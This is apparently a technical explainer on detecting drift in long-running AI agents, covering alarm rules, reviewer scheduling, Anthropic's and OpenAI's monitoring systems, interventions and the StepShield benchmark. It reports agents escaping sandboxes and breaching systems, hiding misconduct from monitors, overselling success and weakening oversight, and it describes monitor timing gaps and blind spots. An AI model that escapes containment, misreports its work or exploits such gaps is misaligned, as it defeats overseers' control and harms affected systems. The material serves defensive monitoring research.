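The monitor can also change its bets as evidence arrives, which is useful if the company doesn't know what drift will look like. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the monitor uses past readings to guess how the data have changed, then tests that guess by comparing the next reading with a stored set of healthy examples. Their proof that the method controls false alarms holds only as that set becomes large, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments. The proof also assumes independent readings, so the method fits a stream of separate migrations better than the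 steps of one run.

### Two tests of betting monitors

*E-valuator* applies this idea to agents whose work a verifier scores after every action. The gambler's money is the probability of seeing the scores so far in a run that will fail, divided by the probability of seeing them in a run that will succeed. No other bet of this kind accumulates evidence of failure faster on average. The exact probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step number. Because Ville's threshold may not hold for an imperfect estimate, they instead set the threshold from the highest values the estimated ratio reaches in successful calibration runs.

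*E-valuator* tests its method on six collections of maths problems and questions, with three agents. On questions that required combining several facts, with false alarms limited to 40% of successful runs, the method caught 78% of the runs that would fail and stopped 31% of the successful ones. The verifier's unadjusted scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. A calibrated threshold on those scores kept false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failing runs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of betting, because the threshold was stricter than the limit required. On one set of maths problems, stopping bad runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens.

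Schirmer and colleagues compared *E-valuator* with a single calibrated threshold on maths solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The simple threshold was competitive. On the maths problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while *E-valuator* caught somewhat more of them but much later. Sadhuka and colleagues had instead found that *E-valuator* flagged failures earliest. Part of the disagreement may come from how delay is measured. Schirmer and colleagues average it only over the runs a monitor catches, so catching additional difficult cases late raises a monitor's average.

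The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all the bad replies in one test using a verifier trained to spot harmful text as a model wrote it, but fewer than 80% in another test using a general safety classifier. On the maths problems, the model's own token probabilities gave a much weaker signal than the verifier under all four alarm rules, even in the best version Schirmer and colleagues found, which used the least probable token in each step.

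Neither study shows which rule suits the migration. Both used short tasks, and *E-valuator* would need a separate classifier for each of 1,000 steps, trained on a few hundred labelled runs. Its ratio also starts at the first step, so a long healthy stretch could delay the alarm, as the gambler's losses do.

Coding agents are a closer match. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places bets on simple rules, such as whether the agent has repeated an earlier action and the tool call has failed, and learns which combinations of rules separate runs that need intervention from runs that don't. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens of an agent running on a small model, and the share of the agent's outputs that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also interrupted 13.6% of the runs that needed no help. The method can learn and calibrate on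 the same runs, which need not be independent, but old and new runs of each kind must be exchangeable. It is also easier to save money by stopping a weak agent that usually fails than by finding the rare bad run of a strong one.

### Scores that depend on one another

The CUSUM delays above assume that scores at different steps are independent. This is rarely true of an agent, because its steps share a context and an error at one step affects the next. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that even separate interactions with a deployed system are seldom exchangeable, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback and developers update the model.

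When scores are correlated, a second high score adds less evidence than the first. Suppose each harmless score has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically. The variance of a long sum of scores is then (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times what it would be if the scores were independent. To keep the same false alarm rate, CUSUM would need about nine times as long to detect a shift of 1, or about 166 steps instead of 18. If the company ignored the correlation and left the threshold at 9.2, false alarms would come far more often than once in 10,000 steps.

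The factor of nine applies to long delays and can greatly overestimate short ones. In Itkin's experiment, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the standard correction predicted a delay of 126 tokens. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens because the detections came before the scores had time to fluctuate much.

Scores are especially dependent on one another when the reviewer rereads the whole prefix at each step. If a sentence in the reasoning at step 400 raises the score, it may also raise the scores at steps 401 and 402, and a running total would count one piece of evidence three times. It is therefore better to compare whole-prefix scores with a single threshold and use CUSUM for scores that reflect only what is new at each step.

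The threshold can account for dependence if the company calibrates on data that preserve it. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (Nie and Yue, 2026) calibrates CUSUM by resampling blocks of consecutive healthy scores, which preserves the correlations within each block. Nie and Yue tested the method on industrial sensor data, not on agents. A simpler option for the migration is to run CUSUM on each healthy rehearsal, record the highest total it reaches, and set the threshold from those maxima. Steps within a rehearsal can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the rehearsals are independent of each other. This requires the same minimum of 59 runs for a 5% limit.

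### Monitors that run on clock time

CUSUM measures time in steps, but many monitors use running averages that decay with clock time. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tested how such monitors behave when an agent works faster or slower. One monitor added 0.15 to its score for every failed action, halved the score every 150 seconds and raised an alarm at 0.7.

This method fails when actions are too far apart or too close together. With 60 seconds between actions, the score keeps 76% of its value from one action to the next, so even if every action fails, it levels off at 0.15/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.62, and never reaches the threshold. With 1.5 seconds between actions, it keeps more than 99%, so a 30% failure rate soon raises it to its maximum and keeps it there.

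On 20 recorded debugging runs, this monitor raised an alarm almost constantly when no time passed between actions, and never when the gap was 60 seconds or more. A CUSUM on the same errors gave identical alarms at every speed because it doesn't use elapsed time. A more complex fading monitor raised an alarm in 14 of the 20 runs with 15 seconds between actions, and in 5 with 30 seconds. The migration agent takes 20 seconds a step, so a slower server or a faster model could change whether such a monitor works.

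Modgil also measured a median of 1.5 seconds between a real agent's actions. A corrected version of the paper limits that finding to the small model and short sessions in the test, and notes that larger models work more slowly. The corrections don't affect the comparison between clocks and steps.

With one second between actions, the elaborate monitor raised a median of 18 alarms per run because it fired at nearly every action while its score stayed high. Modgil's simple remedy was to have it fire only when the score crossed 0.7 from below, and not again until the score had fallen below 0.5. With this change, it fired at most three times in any run.

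### When the reviewer changes

A rising score can also mean that the reviewer model has changed, not the agent. If the company uses a reviewer through another company's API, an update may make it stricter overnight, and every threshold set with the old version becomes unreliable. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes using anchors, which are examples that people have already scored. The current reviewer rescores an anchor at regular intervals. Because the anchors never change, the reviewer must have changed if the gap between its scores and the human ones shifts.

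Li runs one e-process on the ordinary scores and another on the anchors. If the anchor e-process raises an alarm before the main one does, or within a set number of items after it, the method reports that the reviewer drifted. Li tested this on streams of 1,200 separate answers or summaries, with the change at item 300, and ran each condition 60 times.

A common alternative is a rolling z-test, which checks after every new reading whether the recent average differs from the baseline at the 5% level. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other, because the 5% error rate applies to a single test and compounds when the test is repeated after every reading. The e-process raised false alarms on 3%. A carefully calibrated method related to CUSUM also kept false alarms low, at 8% and 3%, but it detected a real change of reviewer version in only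 8% and 40% of streams.

Detecting that version change took many anchors. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth item, the e-process detected the change in all 60 streams of one dataset and 50 of 60 in the other. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth item, it detected the change in 7% of streams. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In a test where the reviewer suddenly became much harsher and nothing else changed, the monitor with the smaller anchor set attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

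Even with the larger set, detecting the version change took a median of about 500 items, half of the migration. Within a run, the company should therefore stop the agent when the main alarm sounds and work out the cause afterwards. It can avoid most of the problem by keeping the reviewer on one version, if the provider allows that, and by having the reviewer rescore a stored set of labelled steps before each migration. If those scores have changed, the company has to reset the threshold using its stored rehearsals, as it would for a probe after a model update.

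## Choosing how often to check and how to respond

The alarm rules described so far assume a score at every step. A reviewer model that takes ten seconds per reading would need 2.8 hours to score every step of the migration, so the company may prefer to run it less often. The choice of which steps to skip determines how much warning the company loses. The warning is useful only if the response corrects what went wrong.

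### What a longer interval costs in time

Suppose a monitor takes one reading every k steps and needs m readings of a drifting agent before it raises an alarm. Drift can begin anywhere between two readings, so the first reading after onset comes (k + 1)/2 steps in on average, counting the step where drift begins. The other m − 1 readings follow at intervals of k:

average delay = (k + 1)/2 + (m − 1)·k.

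A signal that needs five readings takes 5 steps when k is 1 and about 46 when k is 10. The more readings the signal needs, the closer the increase comes to k-fold. The table applies this signal to the migration, where drift begins at step 400 and it takes someone another 90 steps (30 minutes) to stop the agent.

| Steps between readings | Average delay | Alarm | Agent stopped | Damage by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
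| 1 | 5 steps | Step 405 | Step 495 | None |
| 10 | 46 steps | Step 446 | Step 536 | None |
| 20 | 91 steps | Step 491 | Step 581 | Live invoices changed |
| 50 | 226 steps | Step 626 | Step 716 | Invoices changed and backup deleted |

With an average delay, the company could check on the agent every 15 steps and still stop it before it changes a live invoice. Checking every 46 steps would be enough to stop it in time to save the backup.

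Fewer readings also mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so the company can lower the threshold. With a reading at every step, CUSUM, the running-total rule, takes about 18 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation. With a reading at every tenth step and the same number of false alarms per run, it takes about 134 steps, roughly seven times as long rather than ten. The longer interval adds even less delay if neighbouring scores are strongly correlated. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.8, scores ten steps apart have a correlation of only about 0.1, and the rough correction for correlated scores gives a delay of about 170 steps when checking every tenth step, compared with 166 when checking every step.

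All of this assumes that the drift stays visible in later steps. If the only evidence is the agent's reasoning at step 400, a monitor that reads one step in ten has a 10% chance of seeing it. Each check should therefore cover every step since the last one, so that the monitor reads the evidence at most nine steps late. Even then, the monitor may miss one sentence in 15,000 tokens.

Slow correction also gives errors more time to become permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and a chance r of recovering. When r is zero, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. When r is 0.25, meaning correction takes four steps on average, about 60% survive. If correction takes 46 steps on average, about 21%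 survive. The error rates are invented, but the survival rate depends heavily on r across a wide range of them.

### Four schedules for a reviewer

A fixed interval of ten steps requires 100 readings over the migration. It is easy to plan around because the company knows the longest possible gap between readings.

Randomly sampling 5% of the steps in a 1,000-step run takes about 50 readings, but any given stretch of 60 steps has about a 5% chance of going unread. The same number of readings at a fixed interval would never leave more than 19 steps unread in a row. Random sampling is more useful for measuring what other checks miss, because the share of bad steps in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all the steps it was drawn from.

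The company can also run a check that takes little compute at every step and call the reviewer only when that check finds something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a cascade, in which a classifier approves the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no approval. For any other action, a language model first answers with a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers that the action should be blocked, it judges the action again with written reasoning.

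On 10,000 real tool calls, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full cascade blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

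This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue for its own action, and the classifier did worse on the 52 cases when it was given both the explanations and the outputs. At step 560 of the migration, it would compare the repair script with the original rule, without the argument that the rule permits the script. But at step 400 that argument is the main evidence of drift, so the classifier would have little chance of detecting it.

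Activation probes can also serve as the low-compute check. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use them this way to screen for misuse by people.

Requiring a check before each risky action makes the timing of checks depend on what the agent does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for Codex. The agent works freely inside a restricted environment (a sandbox), and a separate reviewer must approve any action that reaches outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded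 their instructions.

The next table compares the schedules for the migration. It assumes that each reading takes ten seconds and covers the whole run so far, that the lightweight check flags 8.5% of steps, and that 7.2% of actions need a mandatory check, as in OpenAI's snapshot.

| Schedule | Readings | Tokens read | Reviewer's time | When the reviewer first reads step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
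| Every step | 1,000 | 751 million | 2.8 hours | At once |
| Every ten steps | 100 | 76 million | 17 minutes | Up to 9 steps later |
| Random 5% of steps | About 50 | 38 million | 8 minutes | About 19 steps later on average |
| Cheap check, then reviewer | About 85 | 64 million | 14 minutes | At once, if the cheap check flags it |
| Before actions the agent cannot undo | About 72 | 54 million | 12 minutes | At step 560, before the script runs |

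The figures in the last row are probably too low for this task, because a migration agent mostly works on a database outside any sandbox. Under Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes, 22% of actions in ordinary runs needed a check. The same share here would mean 220 readings and 37 minutes of reviewing. The check must also cover changes that only an administrator could reverse. Otherwise it would skip the repair script at step 560, because the backup still exists then, and would not intervene until step 700.

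A mandatory check must pause the agent until the reviewer finishes. Checks on the other schedules can run in parallel with the agent, which adds no waiting and delays the alarm by only half a step. Pausing the agent at every step would lengthen the migration from five and a half hours to more than eight.

The token counts exaggerate how much a longer interval saves. If the software can reuse the reviewer's earlier computation, each reading processes only the new text, so the reviewer processes roughly the run's 1.5 million tokens in total, whatever the fixed interval. The interval then mainly determines how many judgements the reviewer writes, although reused text still costs something.

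Companies publish few figures for the total overhead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes it as a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and in August the company stopped charging subscribers on most plans for those tokens. If each careful judgement takes 300 tokens of reasoning, the classifier would write about 26,500 tokens during the migration, or 1.8% of the run, not counting the text it has to read. By contrast, DeAction, the reviewer that judged every action on a computer screen, took up about a quarter of each step's time.

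### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI combines several of these schedules to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by human responders. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (in Spanish) explain how they work.

OpenAI first runs activation probes, which it sets to catch as much as possible even though this causes more false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool calls, both for activity the probes flag and for a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

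If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's available history from before and after each compaction and run code in isolation to check the evidence. One version of the investigator looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for conduct worth studying. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation to determine whether to alert a person.

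OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and the reinforcement learning runs of its most advanced models directly to the reviewer, without using the probes first. The reviewer reads them at the end of every turn and whenever the agent compacts its context. Bolin explains that a turn in Codex ends only when the agent hands control back to the user, so the whole migration could be a single turn. Until it ended, the reviewer would read it only at compactions, which come about every 97 steps. The next one after step 400 would come at about step 487, 29 minutes later, and the following one at about step 583, when the script has already changed the live invoices.

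OpenAI is moving towards a limit of 30 minutes between checks on this traffic. The migration takes 90 steps in that time, so the limit would make little difference to it. It would matter more for an agent that works for hours without filling its context. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found a related weakness in the version OpenAI used until 21 July. That version checked an agent only when it returned control, so an agent that kept acting could postpone the check indefinitely.

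OpenAI has moved towards earlier checks. In March, its monitor read sessions only after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools.

People respond more slowly than other parts of the system. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, but only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can page someone at night. Other alerts wait for working hours, and alerts from Codex traffic page nobody because too many are false. OpenAI is building a safeguard that will pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

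### How much its response times prove

OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded actions of agents that escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and later breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for that evaluation.

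A live case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

These times suggest that a monitor does not have to read every step if the recovery window lasts hours. Even a delay of several hours would have left time to prevent the July breach. The migration leaves less time, because only 53 minutes separate step 400 from the first change to a live invoice. A 30-minute wait for the next check and another 15 minutes to reach an engineer would leave eight minutes to understand the problem and stop the agent.

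The two cases are poor evidence about gradual drift. Leaving an isolated environment is a distinct event that can show up in network logs, while the migration agent's new interpretation appears only in its reasoning. OpenAI timed the replay from the escape, not from any earlier change in the agents' intentions. It also knew about the incident before it tested the system and has published no detection rates, so the successes don't show how often the system misses something. OpenAI didn't compare its schedule with a check at every step either, which might have been faster or might have produced too many false alarms to use.

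### Restating the goal and steering

The mildest response to an alarm is to put the original instruction back into the agent's context. This takes a few dozen tokens and does little harm if the alarm is false, so the company could do it after every compaction without waiting for an alarm. In the email test described earlier, restoring the instruction more than halved the number of sessions with unapproved deletions. It works best when the agent has lost the rule. The migration agent has instead reinterpreted its rule, so the reminder should state explicitly that filling in a missing customer number counts as altering a billing record.

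Steering goes further by telling the agent what to do differently. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, trains a supervising model to do this. After each step, the supervisor reads the goal and the work so far and gives a one-token answer on whether to intervene. Its score is

v = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p is the probability it assigns to each answer. The higher the score is above a chosen threshold, the more likely the supervisor is to start a slower process, in which it reasons in writing and composes an instruction for the agent. The operator can change how often it intervenes by moving the threshold, without retraining.

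To train the supervisor's quick answer, the researchers took points from earlier runs, continued from each with and without steering, and measured how much the result changed. The supervisor therefore learns to recognise when an intervention would change the result, which may not be when the agent has drifted. The researchers also used reinforcement learning on the same continuations to teach it which instructions help.

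A trained supervisor, intervening 0.93 times per question on average, raised the agent's average score on seven sets of search questions from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. An untrained supervisor raised it by only 1.84 points. Training the same model to plan the work beforehand raised the score by about three points, and training it to check the work afterwards raised it by about two, so intervening during the run seems to have value of its own.

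Frequent steering helped only when the supervisor was trained. In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handoff lowered the score by 7.14 points and raised the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1, while a trained one raised the score by 5.34 points. This agrees with Vasudev and colleagues' finding that an accurate alarm can still make results worse if the intervention is poor. However, the agent and the supervisor were both small models, the questions took about six turns, and the drift was mostly redundant searching. The experiment therefore does not show whether steering would get an agent to follow a dropped constraint again in a 1,000-step run.

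Blocking a single action and explaining why is a simpler form of steering. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of the denials it received. But an agent may look for another way to do the same thing, so both companies limit the number of attempts. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. If 0.4% of actions were falsely blocked, a healthy migration would have about four false blocks, so it would almost never reach 20 by chance.

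Penalising an agent in training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct can undermine the monitor, because the agent may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct, as OpenAI has observed. According to NDTV Profit, when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in the training data and leaves the agent's reward unchanged. A company that fine-tunes its migration agent on past runs should likewise not reward it for avoiding alarms.

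### Pausing before investigating

In the migration, an alarm should pause the agent before anyone investigates. An automatic pause cuts the response delay from 90 steps to about one, and the engineer can then investigate for an hour without risking another invoice.

Pausing at each alarm adds little delay if false alarms are rare. Suppose 5% of harmless migrations set off an alarm and an engineer needs 30 minutes to dismiss each one. The average delay is 1.5 minutes per migration. Even if every alarm waited eight hours for the morning shift, the average would be 24 minutes.

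Pausing the model does not necessarily stop its work. A script the agent has already started may keep running on the database server, and subagents may keep working. The software has to stop those too, without interrupting a write halfway through. Customers may also keep placing orders, so a long pause can increase the differences between the old and new databases.

OpenAI's customers may get some of this from OpenAI. For some external uses of its most capable models, OpenAI can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and enterprise customers can send alerts to their own security teams. OpenAI does not routinely pass these cases to its own reviewers, so the customer needs someone to receive them.

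### Restarting and rolling back

A restart runs the task again from the original instruction. Shen and colleagues' prefix values can indicate when restarting is more likely to succeed than continuing. A rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a state saved before the error, and so keeps the earlier work.

Restoring the agent to a checkpoint is not enough if the checkpoint also contains the cause of the error. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the error. The agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response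 completely removed the mistaken belief or other faulty state that caused it. These judgements came from one model, no human checked them, and nobody reran the agents to confirm them.

The migration agent would need a clearer rule as well as a rollback, because its summary had already loosened the rule before step 400.

A restored agent may also repeat actions it has already taken in the outside world. Suppose it charges a customer for an unpaid invoice at step 500, and the company rolls it back to step 399. The customer has still paid, but the agent's context no longer contains a record of the charge. When it reaches that invoice again, it may charge the customer a second time.

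Ordinary software guards against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with each payment request. If the program gets no confirmation that a request arrived, it sends the request again with the same key, and the payment service ignores any duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that this protection can fail for agents, because the model writes the request from scratch each time. If the software derives the key from the text, "Invoice 8812, March" and "March invoice no. 8812" produce different keys, and the service treats them as two payments.

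The company can prevent this by deriving the key from the invoice number and keeping a log of completed outside actions that survives a rollback. The restored agent should have to check that log before it acts. Many agent systems keep no such log. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. It finds more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback the rarest capability.

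### Handing the run to a person

People can settle questions that no monitor can, such as what the company meant by "alter". They are much less reliable when they have to approve a long series of commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

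The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that an engineer could usefully answer the 200 or more requests that the reversibility classes would produce. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include this one. The engineer's company can make that practical by letting a reviewer model handle routine approvals and sending the engineer only the changes to live billing data and backups.

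The kind of question matters as well. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command. An alarm at step 400 lets the company ask the engineer for a decision more like approving a plan, which is whether the migration may fill in missing customer numbers. The engineer would see the original rule, the agent's interpretation of it and the number of invoices affected. One answer would cover all 340 invoices before the agent had changed any of them.

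## Testing whether the monitor warns in time

A monitor that flags every bad migration is of little use if the alarm comes after step 700. To find out when the alarms come, the company has to test the signal, the threshold and the response together on runs where it already knows when the drift began. The figure it needs is the share of all drifting runs in which

o ≤ a < n − r,

where o is the onset, a the step of the alarm, n the point of no return, and r the number of steps the agent completes before someone stops it. The upper limit is the timing condition in another form. The lower limit excludes false alarms, because a monitor that fired at step 1 of every run would otherwise get a perfect score.

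### The test procedure

The company first collects long runs in which the onset of drift is known. It can produce drift by rehearsing the migration on a copied database, with the 340 faulty invoices and a summary that loosens the billing rule. Because real incidents are scarce, OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents, and it audits current internal traffic. Two people then separately mark the onset and the points of no return in each of the company's runs. If the monitor warns in time in all of 50 drifting runs, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor would do so in at least 94% of similar runs. With 20 runs, the figure is 86%.

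Before anyone looks at the test runs, the company fixes the threshold, the versions of the agent and the reviewer, and the result that would count as a pass. The threshold has to be set using healthy runs that are not part of the test. The test should also include new tasks, because Gao's audit found that false alarms can be far more common on tasks that were not used to set the threshold.

The company then replays each run to the monitor one step at a time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the timing of alarms, shows each monitor only the steps so far and the agent's proposed action, which the monitor must judge before the action takes effect. Information from later steps can still leak in by accident, for example if the software rescales each score by the highest score in the whole run. The replay should also run at the original speed, so that a slow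 reviewer is as late in the test as it would be in use.

StepShield records only the first alarm in each run. In a 1,000-step migration, an engineer might dismiss a false alarm at step 230 and let the agent continue, so the company should replay the whole run and record every alarm.

Next, the test compares the alarm delay in each run with that run's recovery window. Response time should be measured in drills that send engineers unannounced test alarms at different hours. An alarm five steps after onset leaves time for a 30-minute response before the migration agent changes a live invoice, but not for a one-hour response.

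Finally, the company repeats the migrations with the interventions switched on, because a replay cannot show how the agent would behave after an alarm.

### StepShield's measures

Felicia and colleagues measure timing in three ways. The early intervention rate is the share of detected bad runs in which the first alarm comes at the onset or within k steps after it:

EIRₖ = (bad runs with o ≤ a ≤ o + k) / (bad runs with any alarm).

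They set k to 3. The intervention gap is the average of a − o over the bad runs with any alarm, and it is negative if alarms tend to come before the onset. Tokens saved is the average, over runs with an alarm at or after the onset, of

(tokens from step a to the end) / (tokens from step o to the end).

Suppose five bad runs each last 20 steps of equal length, and the drift begins at step 10. Responding to an alert takes two steps, and someone has to stop the agent before step 14.

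| Run | First alarm | Gap | Within three steps of onset | Tokens saved | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 10 | 0 | Yes | 100% | Step 12, in time |
| B | Step 12 | 2 | Yes | 82% | Step 14, too late |
| C | Step 4 | −6 | No | Not counted | False alarm |
| D | Step 18 | 8 | No | 27% | Step 20, too late |
| E | None | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Never |

The monitor caught four of the five runs (80%). Its early intervention rate is 2/4, or 0.5. The intervention gap is (0 + 2 − 6 + 8)/4, or one step. This looks prompt only because the premature alarm in run C offsets the late one in run D. Tokens saved is 70%, but the monitor led to a timely stop in only one of the five runs.

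The early intervention rate would be more useful if its denominator included all the bad runs, even those the monitor missed, and if k were derived from the recovery window. In the migration, the window is 160 steps and the response takes 90, so an alarm up to 69 steps after onset is early enough, and k should be 69.

### What the benchmark found

StepShield contains 9,429 runs of coding agents. The bad runs include violations such as copying out secrets or deleting data. The main results come from 216 runs, half of them bad, that Felicia and colleagues kept separate. The fourth column below shows the share of all bad runs with an early alarm, which is the early intervention rate multiplied by the share of bad runs flagged.

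| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Early alarms, all bad runs | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86% | 0.23 | 20% | 78% |
| 23 categories of constraint | 24% | 0.08 | 2% | 25% |
| Reviewer model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 0.89 | 85% | 6% |
| Rules first, then the reviewer | 76% | 0.40 | 30% | 44% |

The 847 rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but they also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so most of their apparent success came from flagging most runs. Their timing was no better than chance. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 0.24. More than three quarters of the rules' alarms in bad runs came before the violation, on harmless steps that happened to match a pattern.

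The combined monitor did worse than the reviewer alone because the rules could raise an alarm without the reviewer's input. When a low-compute check runs before a more thorough one, it seems better for the first check only to trigger the second, as in Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code.

The evidence from Felicia and colleagues supports the conclusion that large collections of general rules are unsuited to live oversight, but not their broader conclusion that all pattern-matching monitors are. A single rule that blocks writes to the live billing table would fire at exactly step 560, because it protects that table specifically.

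The benchmark also does not closely resemble real drift. Language models wrote the runs as scripts, and the prompt specified which step should contain the misbehavior. The runs average 12.7 steps, and the violations are distinct acts rather than gradual changes of interpretation. Scores vary greatly between sets of runs. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the same reviewer had an early intervention rate of 0.59 and flagged 36% of harmless runs. The ranking of the monitors is therefore more reliable than any individual score.

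The early intervention rate excludes bad runs that the monitor misses, so it can favour a monitor that is slower to flag runs as bad. A reviewer running on o4-mini had a rate of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for one running on GPT-4.1-mini, but it flagged only 88% of the bad runs. Both reviewers gave an early alarm in about 85% of all bad runs.

### How a test can mislead

People may disagree about the onset. Felicia and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for their onset labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but a planted violation is easier to locate than drift. In the migration, one person might mark step 400 and another step 560, so an alarm at step 565 would be either 165 or 5 steps late. People who agree can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that the chance of success often did not fall at the step a reviewer had marked.

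The company should therefore report its results for each plausible onset of drift. Disagreement about the onset mainly affects which alarms count as premature, because the timing condition doesn't depend on when drift began.

Counting every alarm before the marked onset of drift as an early detection makes a noisy monitor look good, but some of these alarms are useful. If a reviewer objects at step 390 that the agent's summary has loosened the billing rule, it has found a likely cause of the drift ten steps before the marked onset, yet a strict comparison with the label would count this as a false alarm. Someone should read the reason given for each alarm shortly before the onset and decide whether it identifies a real problem.

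Testing a monitor on short runs is a poor substitute for testing it on long ones. On the larger StepShield set, the reviewer's early intervention rate fell from 0.71 in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20, and the other monitors' rates fell too. One likely reason is that a longer harmless stretch gives a monitor more chances to fire too soon. On the main test, the reviewer flagged 5.6% of harmless runs. If false alarms were equally likely at every step, the rate would be about 0.45% per step, and 84% of migrations would have a false alarm before step 400.

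Testing on short runs can also make the wrong design look better. The reviewer's timing was best when it read the five preceding steps, and slightly worse when it read the whole run. But at step 560 of the migration, a reviewer that read only the five preceding steps would see neither the company's instruction nor the agent's reinterpretation of it at step 400.

Drift is also much rarer in ordinary use than in most tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts. In the public sessions among them, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of cases and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. If b is the share of runs that are bad, c the share of bad runs the monitor flags and f the share of harmless runs it flags, then

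share of alarms that are correct = c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b)).

For StepShield's reviewer, c is 0.954 and f is 0.056. When half of the runs are bad, about 94% of its alarms are correct. That falls to 60% when 8.1% of runs are bad, as in StepShield's full test set, and to 25% when 1.9% are bad. An engineer who expected 94% at these lower rates would soon lose confidence in the monitor.

Natural cases are also hard to collect because they are rare. At a rate of 1.9%, the company would need about 2,600 migrations to find 50 bad ones. It therefore has to induce drift in rehearsals to measure how much the monitor catches, and measure false alarms on ordinary work.

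### Testing with interventions switched on

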